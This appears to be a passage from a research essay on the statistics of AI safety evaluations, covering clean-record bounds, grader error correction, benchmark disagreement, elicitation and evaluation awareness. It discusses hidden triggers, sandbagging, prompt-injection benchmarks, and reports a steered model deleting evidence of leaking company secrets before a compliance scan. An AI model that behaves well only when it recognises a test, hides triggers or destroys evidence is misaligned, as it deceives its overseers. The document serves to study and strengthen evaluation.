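Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, have a stricter method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced it partly because experts find it hard to state a full prior that captures their beliefs and nothing more. The expert states only a few beliefs she can justify, and the analyst finds the prior that agrees with them and gives the worst answer. The analyst then checks whether that answer is acceptable, instead of reporting both ends of the range as in a robust analysis.

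Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out how much testing this requires. In one of their examples, the software must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Now suppose the expert states only these beliefs, all of which agree with the uniform prior:

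| Failure rate per demand | Probability before testing |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 |

The software then needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many. By their formula, the worst prior puts the whole 0.9999 probability on a single failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. This rate is the worst case because it is high enough to matter but still leaves the software a small chance of passing the test. Software with a much higher rate would almost certainly have failed during the test, and software with a much lower rate would be good enough.

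The method can be very pessimistic after a failure. If the expert's beliefs divide the possible failure rates into only two ranges and the software fails once, the worst-case chance of future success is zero, no matter how many successes she also observes. This is because the worst prior puts all the lower range's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out, and all the upper range's probability on rates arbitrarily close to one. Salako and Muhammad reply that the analysis is only as pessimistic as the stated beliefs allow. That is fair, but unlimited testing may still not settle the question, even though the failure rate is identifiable. Their calculation assumes the demands are independent, and they cite work by Salako and Zhao showing that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

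When a property isn't identifiable, an expert's prior belief helps only if it is the right kind. Suppose the evaluator in the running example is 90% sure, before any testing, that the model tries in at least half of the runs. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a prior can fit this belief and still give no probability to a model that tries that often and completes exactly 5% of runs. After the test, c could therefore still be 100%.

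She would have to say instead that *if* the completion rate is 5%, she is 90% sure that the model tries in at least half of the runs. Then c is at most 10% with probability 0.9 and at most 100% otherwise, so the expected success rate is at most 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%, or 19%. This is far below 100%, but the improvement comes entirely from her 90% confidence, which no number of completed runs could confirm or refute.

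Nobody appears to have published a conservative Bayesian analysis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a frontier AI model. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried another method of assigning probabilities to the parts of a safety case, using an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They estimated some of the probabilities with a variant of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining experts' judgements, but used language models in place of the experts. For a small fragment of the argument with seven parts, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this would be very hard to reach where a part depends on judgements about uncertain future events.

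## When a measure is too insensitive to separate the cases

When two hypotheses give every result the same probability, no result can change an evaluator's prior odds, and when the probabilities are nearly the same, a result changes those odds only slightly. If a result is 1.3 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, an evaluator who started with even odds ends up at about 57% to 43%. Many safety tests produce evidence this weak. This can happen because the harm is too rare to show up, because safe and dangerous models get the same score, or because the grader makes so many mistakes that they hide the difference.

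### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a share p of the prompts in a test, and that its responses to different prompts are independent. The probability that n prompts produce no harm at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to them.

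To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174, and for 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. (It is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the top of the two-sided Wilson interval.)

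The limit doesn't show how strongly a clean record favours one hypothesis over another. For that, the evaluator needs two rates to compare, a worrying one p₁ and an acceptable one p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then

((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for acceptable rates that are half the worrying ones, because safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. She measures the evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that each bit doubles the odds. The table shows her results for 520 prompts, with the direction of the evidence added:

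| Rates compared | Evidence from a clean record | Effect of a clean record on the odds | Effect of exactly one harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 13.7 times better for the lower rate | 6.8 times better for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.9 bits | 3.7 times better for the lower rate | 1.8 times better for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 1.3 times better for the lower rate | 1.5 times better for the higher rate |
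| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits | 1.03 times better for the lower rate | 1.9 times better for the higher rate |

A clean record needs about ln k/(p₁ − p₀) prompts to shift the odds by a factor of k. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 46,049 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%. Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly have at most 100,000 independent prompts. A clean record on that many prompts could not even double the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is again half of it. She doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates for the most catastrophic harms.

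These numbers also depend on how far apart the two rates are. When the candidate harm rates are 1% and 0.001%, 520 clean prompts shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 185. A benchmark can therefore be good at ruling out a very unsafe model but useless for showing that a new version is twice as safe as the old one. Comparing two models by testing both takes even more prompts. A developer needs about 3,700 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

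### One failure can be reassuring

Kaur writes that a clean record is stronger evidence than a record with a single failure when the harm rate is high enough. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate twice the alternative, the clean record is stronger when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. At a worrying rate of 1%, it provides 1.4 times as many bits of evidence as the record with one failure.

The comparison is easy to misread because it uses absolute values, which don't show which hypothesis the evidence favours. At a harm rate of 1%, an evaluator should expect about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, and at 0.5% between two and three. Exactly one is closer to what the lower rate predicts, so it makes the safer hypothesis more probable. The clean record and the single failure in the first two rows of the table therefore both favour the lower rate, but the clean record favours it more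 strongly.

Kaur notes that a single failure favours the worrying hypothesis only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27%. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with the clean record as the stronger evidence, only when that rate is in the narrow range from 0.13% to 0.27%.

Both hypotheses in this comparison allow some harm. If the safe hypothesis were instead that a model can't produce a certain output at all, one confirmed example would refute it, no matter how many clean responses the model also gave.

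### Prompts that are not independent

Test authors often write a few dozen templates and fill them in with different details. If a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the others, so 25 versions contain less evidence than 25 unrelated prompts. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same template. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The 3.8 bits in the first row of the table would shrink to about 1.1. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide for clean records and recommends a statistical model of the clustering.

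Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, and the published figures only narrow it to a fivefold range.

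An evaluator can get more evidence from the same number of prompts by counting a more common event. Suppose that seriously harmful responses occur once in 100,000 prompts and borderline ones once in 1,000. A test of 5,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no seriously harmful responses, so their absence means little. But the test would have less than a 1% chance of producing no borderline ones, so if a stricter grader that also flags those finds none, that is evidence that their rate is lower than supposed. This is informative about serious harm only if the two rates rise and fall together, so the evaluator gains sensitivity by relying on another proxy.

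### Harm that depends on a rare trigger

A model's harmful responses may also depend on a trigger, such as a phrase or file type, that is rare in tests and common in deployment. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of deployment inputs that contain it, and L the average extra harm when it appears. In deployment, this model causes δL more harm on average than a safe model that ignores the trigger but is otherwise identical.

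With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of m random test inputs contains the trigger. The two models then behave identically, and the evaluator has no reason to give them different estimates. Since the true values are δL apart, her errors for the two models add up to at least δL. For at least one of the models, her expected error is therefore no less than

½ × δL × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in one deployment input in ten, and always causes harm in the unsafe model. After 10,000 tests, the expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points for at least one of the two models, whatever statistical method the evaluator uses. If she reports a 5% harm rate, she is off by five points either way, because the true deployment rate is 0% for the safe model and 10% for the unsafe one.

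Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers the case where ε is exactly zero, so the failure is structural and more testing never reduces the error. When ε is small but not zero, the difficulty is the number of tests needed. If a trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 random tests, the rule of three implies that about 300,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Red teams adapt each prompt to the model's previous answers rather than choosing prompts at random. A similar bound still applies if the trigger inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs. Each attempt then finds a trigger with probability ε, whatever the strategy, so m attempts find one with probability at most mε.

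But if deployment inputs are scattered in the same way, the trigger is equally rare in deployment, and the two models differ by only εL. The lower bound on the error becomes

½ × εL × (1 − mε),

or 4.5 in a million in the example. An evaluator who did no testing and reported zero would be wrong by at most 10 in a million. The bound for adaptive testing therefore shrinks as the trigger becomes rarer, and it is worrying only if a single event could do enormous damage, a condition that worst-case bounds also depend on. It doesn't show that a red team would miss a trigger that is common in deployment, especially one that leaves clues in the model's answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could deliberately build a model with a trigger that is common in deployment and that no tester could find with realistic computing power.

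### Tests that safe and unsafe models fail equally

A test can also be uninformative when the harm is common. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure brings out harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If one trial produces no harm, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur calls the size of its base-2 logarithm the procedure's *discrimination* per trial. The rates in this table are illustrations:

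| Chance of harm from an unsafe model (q₁) | Chance of harm from an acceptable model (q₀) | Evidence from one trial without harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0007 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

One trial of the second procedure provides about as much information as 4,400 prompts of the first kind. The last procedure also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it provides no information because it succeeds against safe models at the same rate. Neither a success nor a failure helps the evaluator tell which kind of model she is testing, and repeating the procedure doesn't help because each trial provides zero bits.

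Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed. Kaur points out that this rate alone doesn't show how informative a failed attack is, because that also depends on q₀. To estimate q₁, a red team has to test its procedure on a model known to have the problem, and few developers publish such an estimate. Estimating q₀ is even harder, since it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the model under test recognises evaluations and the model known to have the problem doesn't, the estimate of q₁ will be too high, and a record of failed attacks will look more informative than it is.

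Red teams also have to count trials correctly. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the previous answer, that is one trial, and counting it as a hundred would overstate the evidence a hundredfold. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed.

Real benchmarks sometimes barely discriminate between models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The researchers used a stronger version of the attack because the basic one almost never succeeded, but even the stronger version failed in all 50 cases against ten of the models. The test separated Llama 4 Maverick, which the attack hijacked in 42% of cases, from the other models. It could not rank the ten models with no hijackings,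 whose true hijacking rates could be anything up to about 7%.

A test also can't separate models that all get the worst possible score. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 1.00, the worst possible result, on AgentDojo, another test of planted instructions. Li and colleagues argue that this reflects a real weakness, because the results are consistent across several simulated workplaces. They are probably right, but the test can't show which of the three is weakest, or whether a new version is slightly better. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call a benchmark saturated when models reach its ceiling, because it then stops detecting further differences between them.

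A scoring rule can hide differences between answers. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. On the others, a model with ten trivial failures can get the same score as one with ten grave failures. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Such a test would probably give the same result whether or not a model fails in some unforeseen way.

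### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Graders can miss harmful outputs, and they can also flag harmless ones. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Write Se and Sp for these two numbers and π for the true share of harmful outputs. The share of outputs that the grader flags is then

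f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

The first term is the harmful outputs that it catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for π gives

π = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. If sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, the correction removes the bias.

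The denominator, J = Se + Sp − 1, measures how well the grader separates harmful from harmless outputs. If the grader flags both at the same rate, J is zero and the formula breaks down, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that J is positive, meaning that the grader does better than random guessing.

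J is also the slope of the line relating the flagged share to the true rate of harm. A grader with the error rates used in an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* misses 10% of harmful outputs and flags 30% of harmless ones, so its J is 0.6. If a developer cuts the true rate of harm from 10% to 5%, the flagged share falls only from 36% to 33%. The correction restores the true difference but also magnifies the noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². If J is halved, the evaluator therefore needs roughly four times as many graded outputs for the same precision.

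An evaluator who knows the error rates only approximately gets a range. Suppose the grader flags 6% of a very large number of outputs:

| | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 95% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Specificity 99% | 8.5% | 5.6% |

Suppose a grader flags 6% of outputs as harmful. If its specificity is between 95% and 99% and its sensitivity between 60% and 90%, the true rate can be anything from 1.2% to 8.5%, and grading more outputs would not narrow this range. Specificity has the larger effect because most outputs are harmless. At 95% specificity, about five flags in six are false alarms, and at 99% only about one in six is. If specificity could be as low as 94%, all the flags could be false alarms, and the range would start at zero.

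### When the correction breaks down

Evaluators estimate a grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and they rarely have many labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It agreed with the human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 91% to 99%. A safety grader with the same record could flag 6% of a model's outputs even if none were harmful.

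The paper deals with this by redrawing both the data and the grader's measured error rates 10,000 times and recalculating the corrected share each time, so the confidence interval includes both kinds of uncertainty. It still assumes that the error rates from the 164 labelled pairs apply to all 65,704 pairs. The equivalent assumption is riskier in safety testing, because a new model's harmful outputs may look quite different from the labelled ones.

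With fewer labels, the correction can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate depended on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which could have biased them towards agreeing with it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

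*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a different failure in a language model that checked the work of agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, the model flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged fraction f is 0, the corrected rate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, so the formula can't recover any of the 23 defects.

The correction is also weakest for rare harm. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and an excellent grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would flag about 0.108% of outputs. If the model never did anything harmful, the grader would still flag 0.1%. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator would need to know the specificity to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, which would take hundreds of thousands of labelled harmless outputs.

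Having people check the flagged outputs is much easier. A million outputs would produce about 1,080 flags, about 80 of them real. If the reviewers recognise every false alarm, specificity no longer matters, and the true rate is the confirmed share of all outputs divided by the sensitivity. Sensitivity remains uncertain, because measuring it requires finding harmful outputs that the grader missed.

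### Safety scores that track capability

Even an accurate score may mainly reflect something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with both general ability and training compute. It warns that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety, which it calls safetywashing.

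Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on a safety benchmark. The developer may have made it safer or only more capable. If the increase in capability alone would have raised the score by about ten points, the result is about equally probable under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Running more benchmarks of the same kind adds little information, because the design effect applies to benchmarks as it does to prompts. If ten benchmarks are equally precise and each pair has a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as informative as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent benchmarks.

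A correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a command would delete a customer's files. The models in *Safetywashing* are from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed since.

Low capability can also make a model appear safe, because the model can't carry out a harmful task. In the running example, a completion rate of 5% could come from a model that always tries and usually fails. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the safety of models that are equally good at harmless tasks. An evaluator with scores for many models could also predict each safety score from capability alone and compare it with the actual score. If the two differ by no more than sampling error, she has learned nothing about safety from the benchmark that she couldn't have learned from a capability test.

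### Benchmarks that contradict each other

Li and colleagues also compared the results of their 12 models across four safety benchmarks for agents. Higher scores are less safe:

| Model | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | AgentDojo (planted instructions) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to reach a target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
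| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for last on AgentDojo.

Kendall's W measures the overall agreement between rankings. It is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when the models' average ranks are all equal. For the 11 models with complete results, W across the four benchmarks was 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance (p = 0.94).

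The benchmarks disagree partly because one of the four, InjecAgent, barely separated the models. Of the 11 models in the calculation, ten scored zero on it and the other scored 0.02, so its scores could hardly agree with any ranking. The other three benchmarks disagree because they measure different things. A model that follows instructions very reliably may refuse a user's harmful request and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. The models ranked in similar order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, which suggests that AgentDojo measures something stable.

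The contradictions show that "safer" is too vague to be a target property, not that the benchmarks are wrong. Averaging the scores would hide this problem, since the models' ranking would depend on how each benchmark was weighted. A company whose agents read untrusted web pages should care most about planted instructions, and a low AgentHarm score is very little evidence of how a model handles them.

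### The lesson of surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long had to decide when a convenient measurement can replace the outcome they care about. A trial that waits for deaths may take years, so they often use a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they can measure sooner. Kaur cites a 1989 article by Ross Prentice and adopts the field's rule that a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population in question.

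A treatment may change a surrogate without changing the outcome, so a correlation among untreated patients isn't enough to validate the surrogate. Patients with worse infections often have higher fevers, but a drug that only lowers the temperature doesn't cure the infection. Safety training can likewise raise a benchmark score without reducing harm. Suppose that among existing models, those that refuse more test prompts also cause less harm in use. A developer then trains a new model on prompts written in the style of the test. Its refusal rate rises, but the old correlation no longer applies, and the model may be no less harmful in use. Validating the benchmark as a surrogate would require showing that models whose scores rose through this kind of training also caused less harm in deployment.

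The rule also requires the right population. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from users of a public chat service. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't settle whether the benchmarks represent real attacks, because the real queries come mostly from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

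### A check to run before testing

An evaluator can discover most of these problems before she runs the test. She writes down the worrying hypothesis and the reassuring one, then estimates how probable each possible result is under both. If all the likely results have a likelihood ratio close to 1, she should change the test while that is still easy.

Suppose she plans to run 1,000 tasks. Her worrying hypothesis is a harm rate of 0.5%, and her reassuring one is 0.05%. The grader has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

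| | If the harm rate is 0.5% | If the harm rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flags | 14.0 | 10.4 |
| Expected number of real cases among the flags | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Chance of no real cases among the flags | 1.8% | 67% |

The number of flags alone barely separates the two hypotheses. Ten flags would favour the reassuring hypothesis by a factor of 1.9, and 14 would favour the worrying one by a factor of 1.8. But if people reviewed the flags, dismissed every false alarm and found no real cases, that would favour the reassuring hypothesis by a factor of about 37. Reviewing a dozen or so outputs by hand would add more evidence than running several thousand extra tasks.

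Human review doesn't help if her worrying hypothesis is that the model causes harm in 0.5% of real tasks but recognises all 1,000 test tasks and behaves safely in them. Both columns of the table are then the same, so she would have to change what the model can notice or look at something other than its behaviour in the test.

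## Evidence that separates the remaining candidates

An evaluator whose results fit several candidates can push the model to try harder, change what the model notices, look inside the network or add another observer. New evidence narrows the compatible set only if its probability differs between the remaining candidates. Any of these methods can fail to meet that condition, just as a million more tosses of the coin on the magnetic table would.

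### The running example under elicitation

In ordinary runs the model completed the harmful task 5% of the time, so its success rate when it tries, c, could be anything from 5% to 100%. Suppose the evaluator now uses a better prompt and a little fine-tuning that discourages refusals, and the model completes the task in 40% of runs. Let w_E be the share of these elicited runs in which it tries. If the elicitation leaves its success rate when trying unchanged, then

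c × w = 0.05 and c × w_E = 0.40.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so c is still not identifiable. But dividing one by the other shows that the model tries eight times as often under elicitation. Since w_E can't exceed 1, c must be at least 0.40. To narrow the range further, the evaluator could assume that the model tries in at least 80% of the elicited runs, and support this by reading a sample of them.

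| Evidence and assumptions | Success rate when it tries (c) | Share of ordinary runs in which it tries (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 5% to 100% | 5% to 100% |
| Elicited runs added, c unchanged by elicitation | 40% to 100% | 5% to 12.5% |
| Model also tries in at least 80% of elicited runs | 40% to 50% | 10% to 12.5% |

The second row already rules out the weak model that always tries and usually fails. A developer considering publishing the weights now knows that someone else could get the model to complete the task in at least 40% of runs.

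The assumption that c stays the same is wrong if the fine-tuning taught the model how to do the task, and the original model could then still have a success rate of 5%. This hardly matters when deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who has them can repeat the training, but it matters for a claim about the unmodified model. The evaluator could check by giving the same fine-tuning to a model known to lack the skill. If that model also reaches 40%, the training probably supplied the skill.

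Logging attempts would settle the question more directly. Suppose a log of 1,000 ordinary runs shows 110 attempts, of which 50 succeeded. The success rate is 50/110, or 45%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 55%. The evaluator can calculate this without assuming anything about elicitation, but she has to assume that the logged attempts were sincere. If the model deliberately spoiled 30 of the 60 failed attempts, its success rate when it really tries is 50/80, or 63%. She also assumes, as the example has throughout, that the model would do equally well in the runs where it held back.

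### Choosing the next test

Kaur's measure of discrimination gives the evidence from one result, a trial without harm. The evaluator doesn't know the result before running a test, so she needs an average over the possible results. If candidate A is true, the expected evidence for it against candidate B from one trial is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions of results, Σ P_A(y) × log₂(P_A(y)/P_B(y)), now in bits.

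Take two candidates that both complete 5% of ordinary runs. The weak model always tries and succeeds 5% of the time. The able model tries in 10% of runs and succeeds in half of those. The evaluator can choose among four kinds of trial, and in the last one a reviewer, who is right 95% of the time, reads an ordinary run and judges whether the model tried:

| One more trial | Chance of a positive result, weak model | Chance of a positive result, able model | Expected evidence if the model is weak | Expected evidence if the model is able |
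|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5% | 5% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Run with a mild prompt that doubles the able model's attempts | 5% | 10% | 0.02 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Run with elicitation that makes either model always try | 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Ordinary run read by the reviewer | 95% | 14% | 2.42 bits | 3.14 bits |

One reviewed run provides about as much evidence as a hundred runs with the mild prompt. Reading a long transcript may take half an hour, though, so the evaluator should compare methods by bits of evidence per hour. Strong elicitation could easily provide more per hour once someone has done the fine-tuning.

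The ranking depends on which candidates she compares. Suppose she has established that the model is able and now wants to know whether it tries in 10% or 60% of deployment tasks. Elicited runs have the same success rate in both cases, so they provide zero bits, however well they distinguished a weak model from an able one. She should therefore start by identifying the pair of candidates on which the decision depends.

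As Mahran's results imply, a test also has no discrimination if the grader can't perceive any difference between the candidates' replies.

### Changing whether a model recognises a test

A model with a clean test record may behave well everywhere, or only when it recognises a test. These candidates predict different results if the evaluator makes the model less likely to recognise a test without changing anything else.

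In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied how reasoning about their situation affected models that had been trained to scheme less. The training had reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing the models' reasoning about their situation increased covert behaviour, and introducing reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

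Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a more detailed experiment on a model's activations. In *activation steering*, researchers choose a list of numbers v (a steering vector) and add a multiple of it to the activations h at some layer of the network:

h_new = h + λv.

If v represents awareness of a test, a negative λ should reduce that awareness. Anthropic obtained four vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as a prompt describing a test minus one describing a conversation with a user. It took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into directions that people can often label. One of these ten was labeled "Fake or suspicious content".

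Anthropic inhibited each vector in tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave:

| Test | Runs in which unsteered Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited | Misaligned actions, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent | over 40% |
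| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had been leaking proprietary techniques from the company it worked for and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused and never mentioned a test. When Anthropic inhibited a vector associated with testing, the model deleted the files. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model is still fairly well aligned when it doesn't recognise them, because its rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below Sonnet 4's.

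The comparison with Sonnet 4 is convincing for sabotage but weak for the staged temptations. Eight misaligned actions in 100 runs give a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%. However, 8–9% is the highest result among 14 vectors, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, in some cases misbehaving more often than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

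Later assessments mostly found modest effects, mainly on cooperation with misuse. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting awareness made Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to help with misuse. The notes in *Evaluation Awareness* describe a similar result for Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. They also describe a plot in which steering conditions with more awareness had more misaligned behaviour, the opposite of the trend in Sonnet 4.5's audits. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour.

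A modest effect could mean either that awareness matters little or that the steering removed little of it. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced mentions of tests more than it reduced unstated awareness. A model that still recognises the test without saying so may keep behaving as it does in tests.

### Whether steering changes only awareness

The opposite worry is that the steering changes too much. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour. Subtracting such a vector would make the model less ethical, even in situations it didn't treat as tests. Opus 4.6's suspicion may also help it detect misuse. Staged requests for harmful help often resemble real ones, so a less suspicious model might also help real criminals.

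Steering can also damage a model's reasoning. When the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files, it didn't reason about the deletion in its output, although it usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic discarded garbled transcripts, but it had tuned the steering strength by hand for the largest visible effect without serious damage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that other models produced empty or degenerate output at high strengths. At lower strengths, mentions of tests increased by amounts that varied considerably from model to model.

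These explanations predict different results, so the evaluator can apply the same principle to the experiment itself:

| What the steering does | Random vectors of the same size | Harmless tasks under steering | Misuse in settings the model already takes for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes awareness of tests only | Little effect | Same accuracy | No change |
| Weakens ethical behaviour | Little effect | Same accuracy | More cooperation |
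| Damages reasoning generally | Probably a similar effect | Lower accuracy | Probably more cooperation |

Anthropic ran the check with ten random directions from the autoencoder. None produced misaligned actions, which is evidence against general damage. But their size matched only that of the other autoencoder vectors, and the vectors from pairs of prompts varied in size. The control therefore doesn't fully cover the example with the deleted files, which used a vector from a pair of prompts. It also doesn't help separate awareness from ethics.

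*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes stricter controls. Its comparison vectors include random ones and ones made for other tasks, all rescaled to the same size. It also checks whether a vector still works when it is no larger than the change produced by a real difference between prompts. An effect that appears only at ten times that size may never occur in normal use.

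Steering vectors with quite different labels can have similar effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy. Both raised the model's evaluation awareness by about the same amount. So if steering with a "scheming" feature changes how a model responds to tests, that is poor evidence that scheming is the cause. Anthropic similarly suggests that recognising a test might simply remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles.

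Evaluators can also use the prompt to change a model's awareness of being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values bias their answers, and reran one experiment with a note before every prompt announcing an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all models, the note increased mentions of testing and reduced the bias. The paper concludes that silent awareness of the test was unlikely to have caused the original bias. If some models were silently aware all along, their bias in real use might even be larger than measured. But the note also warns the model that someone will examine its behaviour, which might make its answers more careful in any setting.

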